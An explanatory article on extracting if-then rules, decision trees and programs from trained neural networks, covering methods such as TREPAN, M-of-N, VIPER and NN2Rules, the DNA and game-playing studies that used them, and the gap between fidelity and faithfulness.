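# Translating trained neural networks into rules, strategies and agents

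## What it means to translate a network into rules, strategies or agents

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small parts called units. People use such networks to classify images, predict text, play games and model how humans and animals choose. What a network does depends on the numbers inside it, which range from a handful to many billions. A computer adjusts these numbers until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The resulting network often works well even though a person reading the numbers can't make sense of them. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to translate trained networks into forms that a person can follow, such as if-then rules, decision trees and descriptions of a strategy. A translation may only match what the network does, or it may also describe how the network does it. Telling these two cases apart is the hard part of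 the subject.

Each unit does very little. In the standard form, which Al Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, sets out, a unit multiplies every input by a number of its own, adds the products together with one further number (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function:

output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The logistic curve, a common choice for σ, maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. Units form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

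The multipliers and biases are the network's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The values that the units compute for a particular input are called activations, and they change with every input. Training sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the network's output with the desired output and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Some writers call a trained network "calibrated", meaning that its weights fit the data. Forecasters call probabilities calibrated when they match how often the predicted events happen, and a network whose weights fit the data can still be badly calibrated in this sense.

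When a network's inputs are observations and its outputs are actions, the network implements a policy, which is a function from what an agent observes to what it does.

Researchers have translated networks into objects of several kinds:

- If-then rules, which state conditions on the input and the output that follows from them.
- Decision trees, which ask one question after another about the input until a branch ends in an answer.
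- State machines, which consist of a finite list of states, a fixed action in each, and a rule for moving between them.
- Programs, which compute the network's outputs in ordinary code that a programmer can read and edit.
- Components, which are parts of the weights, each proposed as doing one job, that add up to the whole network.
- Strategies, which are policies described in terms a person can follow, such as "copy the opponent's last move".
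- Agents, which are accounts of a network, or of several subagents within it, in terms of beliefs, preferences and goals.

Older work aimed mostly at the top of this list. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines the task as finding a readable model, such as a tree or a set of rules, that mimics the opaque one. State machines go back nearly as far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces them to work by Giles and colleagues in 1992. It also reports that interest has since moved towards circuits, which are subsets of a network's units and connections that together produce some behaviour. Unlike a rule or a tree, which is a new object, a circuit is part of the network itself.

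### Extraction from weights and extraction from behaviour

One of the two main routes to a translation is weight-based extraction, which builds it from the network's weights and units. The older literature calls this approach "decompositional". For example, a unit might have three inputs A, B and C, each either 0 or 1, with weights 2, 2 and 1 and a bias of −2.5, and switch on when the weighted sum plus the bias is above 0. One active input leaves the total negative, but any two make it positive, even if one of them is C (2 + 1 − 2.5 = 0.5). So the unit computes "at least two of A, B and C", and we can work this out from the four numbers without running the network.

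Methods that search through combinations of weights need shortcuts in any network of useful size, because three inputs have 8 combinations and thirty have more than a billion. Al Iqbal notes that these methods also tend to treat each unit as either on or off, and that they do not carry over easily from one type of network to another.

Behaviour-based extraction ("pedagogical" in the older literature) builds the translation from the network's outputs on chosen inputs, without looking inside the network. An early and influential example is TREPAN, the algorithm Craven and Shavlik used to grow decision trees in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. An ordinary tree-growing algorithm runs short of data because every split divides the examples, leaving very few for the lowest splits. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs that satisfy all the conditions along a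 branch and having the network label them. In the published experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before each split and stopped at 15 splits per tree. Because it needs only the network's outputs, it would work equally well on other kinds of classifier.

Al Iqbal fairly objects that one could train a tree on the original data instead of on the answers of an imperfect network. Craven and Shavlik's results are a partial reply. On all four of their data sets, trees extracted from networks classified new cases more accurately than trees that C4.5, a standard algorithm, grew directly from the data, although the difference was not statistically significant on one of the four. For heart disease, the extracted tree was 81.8% accurate, the C4.5 tree 71.0% and the network itself 84.5%. Training a tree on a network's answers can therefore improve its accuracy, at least where the network generalises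 better than a tree trained directly on the data would.

Some methods combine the two routes. Al Iqbal's own method, HERETIC, fits a small tree to the recorded inputs and outputs of every unit, turns the trees into rules, and substitutes the rules of lower units into those of higher ones until the rules refer only to the original inputs. It requires a network trained with an unusually steep activation function, so that each unit behaves almost like an on/off switch. This limits its use for explaining networks trained in the usual way.

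### A player with one unit

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a small example of both routes. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. In the repeated version, they play the game repeatedly and can respond to earlier moves. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes the best-known strategy, tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the opponent's previous move.

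*Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) describes networks trained on this game. They receive 17 features of the history of play, and a network with a single inner layer of five units plays quite well. The player here is much simpler, with one unit and one input x. The input is +1 if the opponent cooperated in the last round, −1 if the opponent defected, and 0 in the first round. The unit cooperates when w·x + b is above 0 and defects otherwise.

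Only three inputs can occur, so only three sums matter: b in the first round, b + w after the opponent cooperates, and b − w after the opponent defects. If w is positive, b − w is the smallest and b + w the largest, so the strategy depends on how many of the sums are above 0.

| Bias | First round | After cooperation | After defection | Strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b above w | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | always cooperate |
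| b between 0 and w | cooperate | cooperate | defect | tit-for-tat |
| b between −w and 0 | defect | cooperate | defect | tit-for-tat that opens with defection |
| b below −w | defect | defect | defect | always defect |

If w is negative and b lies between w and −w, the unit does the opposite of what the opponent last did. If b lies outside that range, the bias outweighs the input and the unit always cooperates or always defects.

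Weight-based extraction here means comparing b with w and −w. Behaviour-based extraction means giving the unit the inputs 0, +1 and −1 and recording its three moves. Both methods give the same strategy, but only the weights show that this unit can implement just six of the eight strategies possible with three two-option moves. Because b lies exactly halfway between b + w and b − w, no setting of the weights produces a strategy that defects first and always cooperates afterwards, or one that cooperates first and always defects afterwards.

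Each strategy corresponds to a whole region of weight values. A unit with w = 1 and b = 0.5 plays tit-for-tat, and so does one with w = 100 and b = 3. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number never changes a move. Most of the numerical detail has no effect on what the network does, so a short description can be exactly right without mentioning the weights. Training can also change the weights a lot without changing the strategy.

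Near a boundary, by contrast, a small change of weight can switch the strategy. With w at 1, moving b from 0.01 to −0.01 changes only the opening move. Yet two players with b at 0.01 cooperate forever, while two with b at −0.01 defect forever. If one of each meet, they alternate, each defecting when the other cooperates. Someone who rounded the weights to one decimal place before reading them would set b to zero in both cases and miss the difference.

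### Fidelity, faithfulness and identifiability

The usual score for a translation is its fidelity, the share of inputs on which the translation and the network give the same output. Craven and Shavlik measured it on test examples kept out of training, and TREPAN's trees scored between 85.7% and 95.9%. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) defines fidelity as one minus the expected disagreement between translation and model over a particular distribution of inputs. The score therefore depends on which inputs are used. If a tit-for-tat unit plays a thousand rounds against an opponent who always cooperates, the translation "always cooperate" matches every move and scores 100%. Against an opponent who defects in every second round, the same translation scores about 50%.

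Faithfulness is how accurately a translation describes the network's computation, beyond matching its outputs. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing a translation sounds to people. They add that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who could would already understand the network.

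Lakkaraju and Bastani prove by example that high fidelity does not imply faithfulness. Their model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which happen to be equal in all the data. The model outputs 1 when x₂ is at least 0, and the translation outputs 1 when x₁ is at least 0. They agree on every case in the data, so fidelity is perfect, but the translation uses an input that the model ignores.

An intervention exposes the error. The model in this proof amounts to a single unit with a weight of 1 on x₂ and 0 on x₁. Setting the weight on x₂ to zero stops the output from responding to any input. This is an ablation, which means removing or altering part of a network and checking whether the output changes. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018) places ablation among the methods that score a part of the input or the network by how much changing it affects performance.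 Likewise, setting w to zero makes the tit-for-tat player cooperate in every round, so its retaliation depends on w.

A translation can match a classifier's outputs closely and still mislead people about which features it uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender, and made it a readable rule set so that nobody could dispute how it worked. Two of their translations of it left out race and gender but still had fidelities of 97.3% and 98.2%, because other features of the defendants carried much the same information. Of the law students who saw the classifier itself, 9.1% would trust it enough to deploy it. Among those who saw one of the two translations, 70% and 88% would trust the classifier enough to deploy it. The study had only 41 participants across four conditions, but the differences are very large.

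Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes the opposite error, in which a translation that predicts rearrest from race may closely match an original that uses only age and criminal history. She proposes calling such translations summaries of predictions. She goes too far in also arguing that a translation can never have perfect fidelity because it would then be the model itself and nobody would need the original. "Tit-for-tat" matches the one-unit player on every input it can receive, and it matches every other unit in the same region of weights just as well. Rudin would presumably reply that a one-unit player was readable from the start, which is true, and her claim is much more plausible for large networks.

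Fidelity can rule a translation out, but it can't show that the translation reasons as the network does. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this inference assumes two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, and the case of x₁ and x₂ is a counterexample. A translation that gives different answers from the network has misdescribed it somewhere. But almost any translation of a large network will give a different answer on some input, because it leaves things out, so they want researchers to grade faithfulness by degrees and to say for which tasks and inputs a translation holds. A cruder check catches the worst cases. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites earlier work for the point that a method explains nothing about a network if its output stays the same after someone randomises the network's weights.

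Several different translations may pass such tests equally well. Identifiability is the question of whether the evidence singles out one of them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) borrowed the term from statistics in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. In one tiny network, they found 85 different circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly.

Whether a network's behavior determines its translation depends on the kind of translation. For the one-unit player, three moves identify the strategy but barely constrain the weights. Descriptions of the unit as an agent are harder to settle. One observer might describe the tit-for-tat unit as a trusting partner that punishes betrayal, and another as a selfish player that cooperates only to avoid retaliation. Both descriptions predict the same three moves, and nothing in w or b favors either one, so no experiment on this unit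 could decide between them.

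## If-then rules read from networks that classify DNA sequences

In 1991 Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, described how to write biological rules into a network, improve them by training, and read the revised rules back out. Their method extracts rules from the network's weights, with the advantage that they built the network from rules and so knew what each unit stood for before training began.

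DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical building blocks, called nucleotides and written A, G, T and C. One task was to recognise promoters, the short stretches of DNA where a protein attaches to start the expression of a gene. The promoter rules came from the biological literature and required two binding sites, roughly 10 and 35 nucleotides before the start of the gene, and a third set of patterns ("conformation") meant to capture the twist of the DNA. The other task was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the DNA a cell keeps when it makes a protein and the DNA it cuts out.

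The starting rules performed poorly. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) tested the promoter rules on 106 sequences, half of them promoters. The rules recognised none of the promoters because they required exact matches, and no nucleotide appears at the same position in every promoter. The splice-junction rules classified 61% of cases correctly, mostly by labelling almost every case "neither".

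A program called KBANN turned each set of rules into a network. Roughly, each rule became a unit with large weights on the conditions in the rule and small weights on other inputs, which training could strengthen if those inputs mattered. Before training, the network gave the same answers as the rules. The promoter network had 228 inputs, four for each of 57 nucleotides, and about 3,000 connections.

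### The M-of-N method

The method for reading the rules back out assumes that every unit is either fully on, with an output near 1, or fully off, with an output near 0. It also assumes that training leaves each unit's meaning roughly unchanged, so that its old name still fits. Towell and Shavlik inspected their trained networks and found the meanings "usually quite stable".

Suppose a unit has five inputs, each 0 or 1. A, B and C have weights 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, while D and E have weights 0.3 and 0.2. The unit switches on when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold of 3 (the threshold is the bias with its sign reversed). The method has six steps:

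1. Group similar weights. The program keeps merging the two closest groups until no two are closer than 0.25. Here A, B and C form one group and D and E another.
2. Replace each weight by its group's average, which gives 2.0 for A, B and C and 0.25 for D and E.
3. Drop groups that never matter. D and E add at most 0.5. One strong input with both weak ones gives 2.5, which is too little, and two strong inputs give 4 without any help. So D and E go.
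4. Re-fit the thresholds. The program freezes the weights and retrains only the thresholds, with a steeper activation function that makes the units behave more like switches. In this example the threshold can stay at 3.
5. Write each unit as a rule. This unit is on if 2.0 times the number of true conditions among A, B and C exceeds 3.
6. Simplify the arithmetic away where possible. The result is "if at least 2 of A, B and C hold". If the simplified version would need more than five rules, the program keeps the weighted form.

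This translation is also exact for the original unit. With only one strong input on, the sum is at most 2.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 2.6, and with two on, it is at least 3.9.

Step 3 can also introduce errors. Suppose the unit had six weak inputs of weight 0.2 in place of D and E. One strong input and all six weak ones would then give about 3.2, enough to switch the unit on. But the program also sets the weak group's contribution to zero on each training example, and keeps the group only if the unit's state changes on at least one of them. If no training example has this combination of inputs, the program drops the group, and the rule will be wrong about any later case that has it. Towell and Shavlik attribute most of the differences between rules and network to many small weights adding up in this way.

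### Why plain if-then lists explode

The condition "at least 2 of A, B and C" can easily be written as three ordinary if-then rules, one each for A and B, A and C, and B and C. "At least 5 of 10" takes 252 rules, because each of the 10!/(5! × 5!) possible sets of five conditions needs its own rule. "At least 10 of 20" takes 184,756.

Earlier extraction methods searched for these sets. Towell and Shavlik wrote a version called SUBSET for comparison and capped the number of rules it could return. Even so, it produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. The M-of-N method writes one rule per unit before simplification. M-of-N rules can be expanded into plain if-then rules, so they are shorter but no more expressive.

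The advantage depends on the problem, though. One of the original promoter rules required T, A and T at positions −12, −11 and −7, counting back from the start of the gene. An extracted rule that checks the same positions reads, in words, "at least two of C at −12, A at −11 and T at −7, and none of A or G at −12, anything except A at −11, or C or G at −7". This is hard to follow, and Towell and Shavlik admit that their rules are "somewhat murky". Only three of the 64 possible combinations satisfy the rule (T-A-T, C-A-T and C-A-A), so a plain list is clearer here. Training kept the original pattern and added two similar ones.

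### How well the rules matched the networks

Towell and Shavlik tested accuracy by tenfold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the examples in turn is held out of training and used for testing. On promoters, the M-of-N rules were significantly more accurate than SUBSET's rules and those of three programs that worked on rules or data without a network, and they did not differ significantly from the networks. On splice junctions, the M-of-N rules, the networks and C4.5 did not differ significantly, and only SUBSET was clearly worse, so using a network clearly improved accuracy only on promoters. The datasets were small by today's standards, with 106 promoter examples and 1,000 splice-junction examples.

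The trained promoter network and the rules that both methods extracted from it no longer used the conformation patterns. A program that revised the promoter rules directly, without a network, also dropped the patterns. Towell and Shavlik concluded that the nucleotides in these patterns matter less than the biological literature had suggested. The agreement between such different methods makes this conclusion more credible than a result from a single network would be.

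They measured fidelity on the training examples, and separated the cases that the network classified correctly from those it got wrong:

| Task | Method | Agreement overall | When the network was right | When the network was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promoters | M-of-N | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Promoters | SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Splice junctions | M-of-N | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |

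(The 99% must be slightly off, or averaged differently, since an overall figure can't exceed both of its parts.)

The last column, which covers the examples the network got wrong, matters most for judging faithfulness. It can include few training examples, because training continued until the network fitted nearly all of them. Still, the M-of-N rules rarely reproduced the network's mistakes. Promoter examples have only two possible classes, so when the rules disagreed with a mistaken network, they were right. The rules therefore usually could not explain why the network had misclassified a particular sequence, because they classified it correctly.

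Towell and Shavlik's explanation is overfitting. They argue that the networks had learned accidents of the training examples as well as real patterns, and that extracting rules removed the accidents, which were largely in the small weights. They had some evidence for this. In earlier tests, the rules were more accurate than the networks they came from. When Towell and Shavlik changed the training to reduce overfitting, the networks caught up, while the rules stayed about as accurate as before.

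A test on the MONK's problems, standard artificial puzzles with 432 possible cases and a known correct rule, supports the same conclusion. Towell and Shavlik started networks from damaged versions of the correct rule and increased the training data until the networks and the extracted rules classified all 432 cases correctly. In all but one setting, the M-of-N rules needed fewer examples than the network to do this. When the rules first classified every case correctly, the network still made errors, so the rules described the problem accurately but not the network.

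I think this makes the M-of-N method partly a repair. Steps 1 to 4 change the network, and the rules written in step 5 describe the changed network exactly. The less those steps change, the better the rules describe the original network.

### Questioning the network from outside

TREPAN avoids these assumptions about weights and units because it uses only a network's answers. It borrows M-of-N tests for its trees. To build each test, it starts from the best single condition, then tries adding conditions one at a time, with or without raising the number that must hold. To decide where to grow the tree next, it multiplies the share of cases that reach a branch by the share of those cases for which the tree and the network give different answers.

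Craven and Shavlik ran TREPAN on a larger and more complex set of 468 promoter sequences. The trees averaged 9.2 splits, and their fidelity of 85.7% was the lowest of the four tasks. This figure cannot be compared directly with the 99% for M-of-N rules, which was measured on training examples from other data, using networks built from rules. On a task of recognising protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 splits, compared with 155 for C4.5.

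M-of-N rules keep the network's intermediate steps, so a reader can see that it first tests for each binding site and then combines the results. But the method for extracting them works only on networks that were built from rules, because a network that starts from random weights has no named units, and its weights may not fall into groups. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), Craven tried to relax this restriction by training networks in a way that draws their weights into clusters.

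TREPAN has no such restriction, and Craven's thesis also applies it to groups of networks and to a network that controls elevators. But its trees connect inputs directly to outputs and don't show what happens in between. The trees also depend on inputs that TREPAN generates by drawing the value of each feature separately. These inputs can include sequences unlike any real DNA, and TREPAN can use some of its few splits to match the network on them.

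### Rules with a proof

Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* uses the weights differently, to prove rules about the network as a whole. Its method, validity interval analysis, starts by assuming that a proposed rule is false, meaning that some input meets the rule's conditions but the output falls in the other class. It then narrows the range of values each unit could have by passing these ranges forwards and backwards through the layers. If a range becomes empty, no such input exists, so the rule holds for every input it covers.

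For the five-input unit from earlier, the rule "if A and B, then on" is proven because A and B bring the sum to 4.1 and the other inputs can only add to it, so the sum cannot be 3 or less. The rule "if A, then on" fails because A alone brings the sum to only 2.1.

Thrun applied the method to a network that modelled a robot arm with five joints, looking for rules that separate safe positions from those in which the arm would hit the table. One proven rule needed only upper limits on two joint angles and covered 17.1% of all positions. Full coverage was much harder:

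| Rules extracted | Share of positions covered |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

Rules made of upper and lower limits describe boxes, but the boundary between safe and unsafe is curved. Filling the space along the curve takes smaller and smaller boxes, and no finite number fills it completely. The method can also miss true rules because it handles the layers one at a time. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that accurate and compact rule sets exist for arbitrary networks.

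### Exact conversion

Many modern networks can be translated completely and exactly. Most of them use an activation function called ReLU, which outputs 0 if a unit's weighted sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. Each unit is therefore either off or passing on its weighted sum, and once we fix which units are on, the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum of its inputs. Listing every on/off pattern with its formula reproduces the network exactly.

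Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, build this list as a tree called EC-DT, which tests each unit in turn to see whether its sum is above zero. One of their examples is a network that detects when exactly one of two inputs is on. Two hidden units (units between the inputs and the output) can do this by computing x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, with an output that adds the two. The tree has four paths, one of which is impossible because x₁ cannot be both larger and smaller than x₂. The algorithm deletes such contradictory paths.

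The number of paths doubles with every unit, so ten units give 1,024 paths and a hundred give about 10³⁰. Deleting contradictory paths helps most when there are few inputs. Ten units in one layer with two inputs correspond to ten lines on a plane, which cut it into at most 56 regions, so at most 56 of the 1,024 paths remain. With ten inputs, all 1,024 can occur. Each question in the tree also involves a weighted sum of many inputs, so even a short path can be hard to understand.

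Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, produce ordinary conditions instead, for networks whose inputs are categories. Their illustration is a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). It has two hidden units:

first unit = ReLU(4 if red or 1 if yellow, plus 1 if small or 2 if larger, minus 5)

second unit = ReLU(3 if red or 2 if yellow, plus 2 if small or 3 if larger, minus 5)

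The output is "ripe" if the two units add up to more than 1. A red medium tomato sets both units to 1, so the output is "ripe". A small red tomato or any yellow one sets both to 0. The network therefore classifies a tomato as ripe if it is red and either medium or big. NN2Rules finds this rule by listing the conditions under which each unit is on, then combining the lists layer by layer.

Lal and Mithal tested the method on four public data sets, using networks with only nine hidden units, in layers of six and three. They also made a shorter list by keeping only the rules that matched at least one training example:

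| Data set | Distinct positive training cases | Rules in the exact list | Rules in the short list | Fidelity of the short list | Its fidelity where the network was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult income | 1,793 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 344 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 6,663 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Car ratings | 414 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

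The exact lists always agree with the network, but the one for adult income is seven times as long as a list of every positive training case. The short lists still have high fidelity overall, but on two of the data sets they matched only about half of the network's errors. Towell and Shavlik's rules had the same weakness three decades earlier. Shortening a translation tends to remove the unusual cases, which are often the ones that someone checking a network for faults needs to see.

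Part of the list's length comes from its format. NN2Rules considers the features in a fixed order, and a rule that mentions one feature must also mention all the earlier ones. If a network for the income data depended only on the ninth feature, the list would still need a separate rule for every combination of the first eight, or 54,432 rules to express a single condition. Lal and Mithal acknowledge that the fixed order breaks rules into fragments. The number of rules is therefore a poor measure of how complicated a network is.

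The two exact methods also differ in faithfulness, although both have perfect fidelity. An EC-DT path records which units were on, so it follows the network's own computation. The final NN2Rules list contains only inputs and outputs, so it would describe equally well any other network that computed the same function in a different way.

### Size limits

*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviewed 89 papers, starting with the first method in 1988, and found that most of the methods suit shallow networks, which have few layers. The networks in this section are tiny compared with a large language model, which has billions of weights. They have nine hidden units for NN2Rules, at most 40 for TREPAN and about 3,000 connections for promoters. Faster computers can produce longer rule lists without making them easier to read.

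M-of-N rules avoid the explosion in the number of rules because their number grows only in proportion to the number of units. A network with a million units would still need about a million rules, most of them referring to other units. Towell and Shavlik's rules were readable because terms such as "minus-35 site" came from the biologists' rules, and a network trained from random weights has no such names for its units.

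## Decision trees and programs copied from game-playing networks

When a network plays a game, each move changes the game and so affects the network's next input, whereas a DNA classifier's answer for one sequence has no effect on the next. The inputs that matter therefore depend on who is playing, which complicates methods like TREPAN that build a tree from a network's answers. The best-known way around this problem is an algorithm called VIPER. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) used it to copy a network that plays the video game Pong into a decision tree that scores equally well.

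### Why recorded moves are not enough

The simplest way to copy a player is to record its games, pair each situation with the move the player made, and train a tree to predict the moves. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why this often fails. If the copy makes a mistake in one of every thousand recorded situations, we might expect an average of 0.1 mistakes in a game of 100 moves. But a mistake can lead to a situation the original player never reached, so the recordings contain no example of what to do there. In the worst case, the copy then gets every later move wrong too. When a first mistake occurs, it comes about halfway through the game on average and leads to about 50 wrong moves, so the expected number of mistakes per game is about 0.1 × 50 = 5.

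The number of mistakes can therefore grow with the square of the game's length. For a game of T moves and an error rate of ε, the upper limit is T²ε, which is 10 in this example.

More recordings of the original player don't solve the problem. Ross and colleagues trained a simple steering program on a person's laps in Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space. Adding more laps didn't make the copy fall off less often, because the laps were much alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the player they copied always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the copy often got stuck right up against an obstacle, where the original player had never been.

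Their solution, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the missing situations from the copy's own games:

1. Record the original player's games and train a copy on them.
2. Have the copy play, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Label each of these situations with the move the original player would make there.
4. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones and train a new copy on the whole collection.
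5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the copy that performs best on a separate test.

After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track. Step 3 makes DAgger particularly well suited to copying networks, because labelling thousands of strange situations is tedious for a person but takes very little compute with a network.

### How VIPER weights situations

DAgger treats all wrong moves alike, but in Pong many moves hardly matter. While the ball is travelling away, the paddle can go almost anywhere. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, one wrong move can lose the point.

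The Pong network already contains information about which moves matter. It is a deep Q-network, which estimates the total future reward for each possible move. VIPER uses these estimates to weight each situation:

weight = value of the best move − value of the worst move

If a situation has two moves worth 10 each, its weight is 0, because the choice makes no difference. If the moves are worth 10 and 2, the weight is 8. The weight depends only on the gap between the best and worst moves, so with three moves worth 10, 9 and 2 it is still 8, although choosing the second-best move would lose only 1. VIPER then draws its training examples at random in proportion to their weights, so a situation with weight 8 appears eight times as often as one with weight 1, and a situation with weight 0 never appears. The rest of the method follows DAgger, with a standard tree-growing algorithm as the learner.

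Bastani and colleagues use a small invented game to show why fidelity, the rate at which a copy agrees with the original player, is a poor measure of how well the copy plays. The situations form a line, and the player starts in the middle. A turning near the left end leads to a large reward, and going past it earns nothing. The right end gives a slightly smaller reward. The best player goes left and takes the turning. A copy that always goes left disagrees with this player only at the turning, so its fidelity can be close to 100%, but it earns nothing. A copy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the full reward. Measuring each wrong move by the reward it loses ranks the two copies correctly.

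VIPER's trees did well on four tasks:

| Task | Network's score | Tree's score | Nodes in the tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atari Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 769 |
| Simplified Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Running with a simulated "half-cheetah" | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

(The scores for the first three tasks are the highest possible. A node is either a question or a final answer, so the three-node tree asks one question and chooses between two moves.)

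Weighting made the trees much smaller. To score 20 at Atari Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 127 nodes, while DAgger, which doesn't use weighting, needed 3,459. For a perfect score of 21, VIPER needed 769 nodes and DAgger 7,967.

These figures measure how well the trees play, which is different from fidelity. Two players can both win 21–0 with different moves.

### What the trees made it possible to prove

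Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because computers can check them. Each path through a tree is a short list of comparisons, so a program can work out exactly which inputs lead to which move.

The researchers calculated the robustness of the Atari Pong tree, meaning how far the inputs can shift before its chosen move changes. Each of five situations took under 2.9 seconds. They also ran Reluplex, a tool for verifying networks, on a separate network that took the same inputs as the tree. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The researchers couldn't prove that the tree never loses, because they had no exact description of how the game works.

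For simplified Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent, a proof of correctness had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. Repeating the argument would then show that the paddle never misses. The verification program instead found that when the ball starts near the side of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. Ordinary testing had not revealed this flaw, since the decision tree earned a perfect score in its test games.

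Bastani and colleagues stopped the tree from losing in two ways. They either added a question at the top of the tree that leads to a safer move in the dangerous situations, or made the paddle slightly longer. With either fix, the program proved in under 5 seconds that the tree never loses as long as the ball's vertical speed stays above a set minimum. The proof for the pole-balancing tree was weaker because it covered only the first ten time steps and used simplified physics.

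### Programs that drive a car

VIPER's Pong tree only compares one input at a time with a fixed number. A program can also do arithmetic and use earlier inputs. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) copied networks that drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS into short programs.

There are too many possible programs to search blindly, so a person first writes a "sketch" that fixes their general form. The sketch allowed if-statements that choose between PID controllers, which are standard engineering formulas for pushing a measurement towards a target. The search then looks for the program whose outputs are closest to the network's. Like DAgger, it keeps adding situations from the program's own laps to the set on which it compares the two.

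One of the resulting programs controls acceleration using only two of the car's 29 sensors. It sets a target engine speed of 0.44 if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise. It then calculates:

acceleration = 3.97 × (target − current speed) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five gaps between target and speed) + 48.79 × (previous speed − current speed)

If the engine speed has been 0.40 for the last five readings and the car is in the middle, each gap is 0.04 and the acceleration is about 0.16. If the readings are the same but the car is off-centre, every gap is zero and so is the acceleration. A reader with a calculator can work out what the car will do in any situation.

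The lap times show what the programs gave up and which parts of the method mattered:

| Driver | Speedway | Aalborg (a harder track) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program without if-statements | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program found without the network's help | 2:07.09 | none within 12 hours |
| Program found without new situations | none within 12 hours | none within 12 hours |

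The program was 13% slower than the network on the speedway and 45% slower on Aalborg. Without situations from the program's own laps, the search found no program that could finish a race on either track, so the problem Ross and colleagues described is serious here. If-statements made almost no difference on the speedway, although they look central to the strategy.

Verma and colleagues also tested both drivers on four tracks they had not used for training. The programs finished on all four, and the networks crashed on all four. The researchers concluded that a well-designed sketch helps a policy transfer to new environments.

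Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs transferred better because they drove more slowly. They halved the reward for forward speed and trained new networks. Of the 30 networks trained on the speedway, 13 learned to complete it, and of those, 76% also finished one new track and 69% finished the other. Only 4 of the 15 trained on Aalborg learned to complete it, but all four also finished both new tracks. On one of these, their average lap was 2:46, against 3:19 for the program. Much of the programs' advantage therefore came from cautious driving, which networks can learn too, although fewer than half of the new networks learned to complete their training track.

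### Programs written by language models

In more recent work, a language model writes the program, tests it in the game and revises it. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) presents this approach as the successor to methods like those of Verma and colleagues, with the language model replacing a hand-designed search.

Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, used this approach to write Python programs for three Atari games. They compared the programs with human players and with networks trained by two standard methods, DQN and PPO:

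| Game | Python program | DQN network | PPO network | Human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 19 | 14.6 |
| Breakout | 353 | 302 | 443 | 30.5 |
| Space Invaders | 1,200 | 1,383 | 939 | 1,669 |

The Pong program took 43 minutes to develop, while the DQN network took about ten hours to train. The program grew from 49 lines to 131 as the language model revised it. People still supplied a good deal, including the program's division into one function that predicts the ball's path and another that moves the paddle. The program also received the positions and speeds of objects instead of the screen image.

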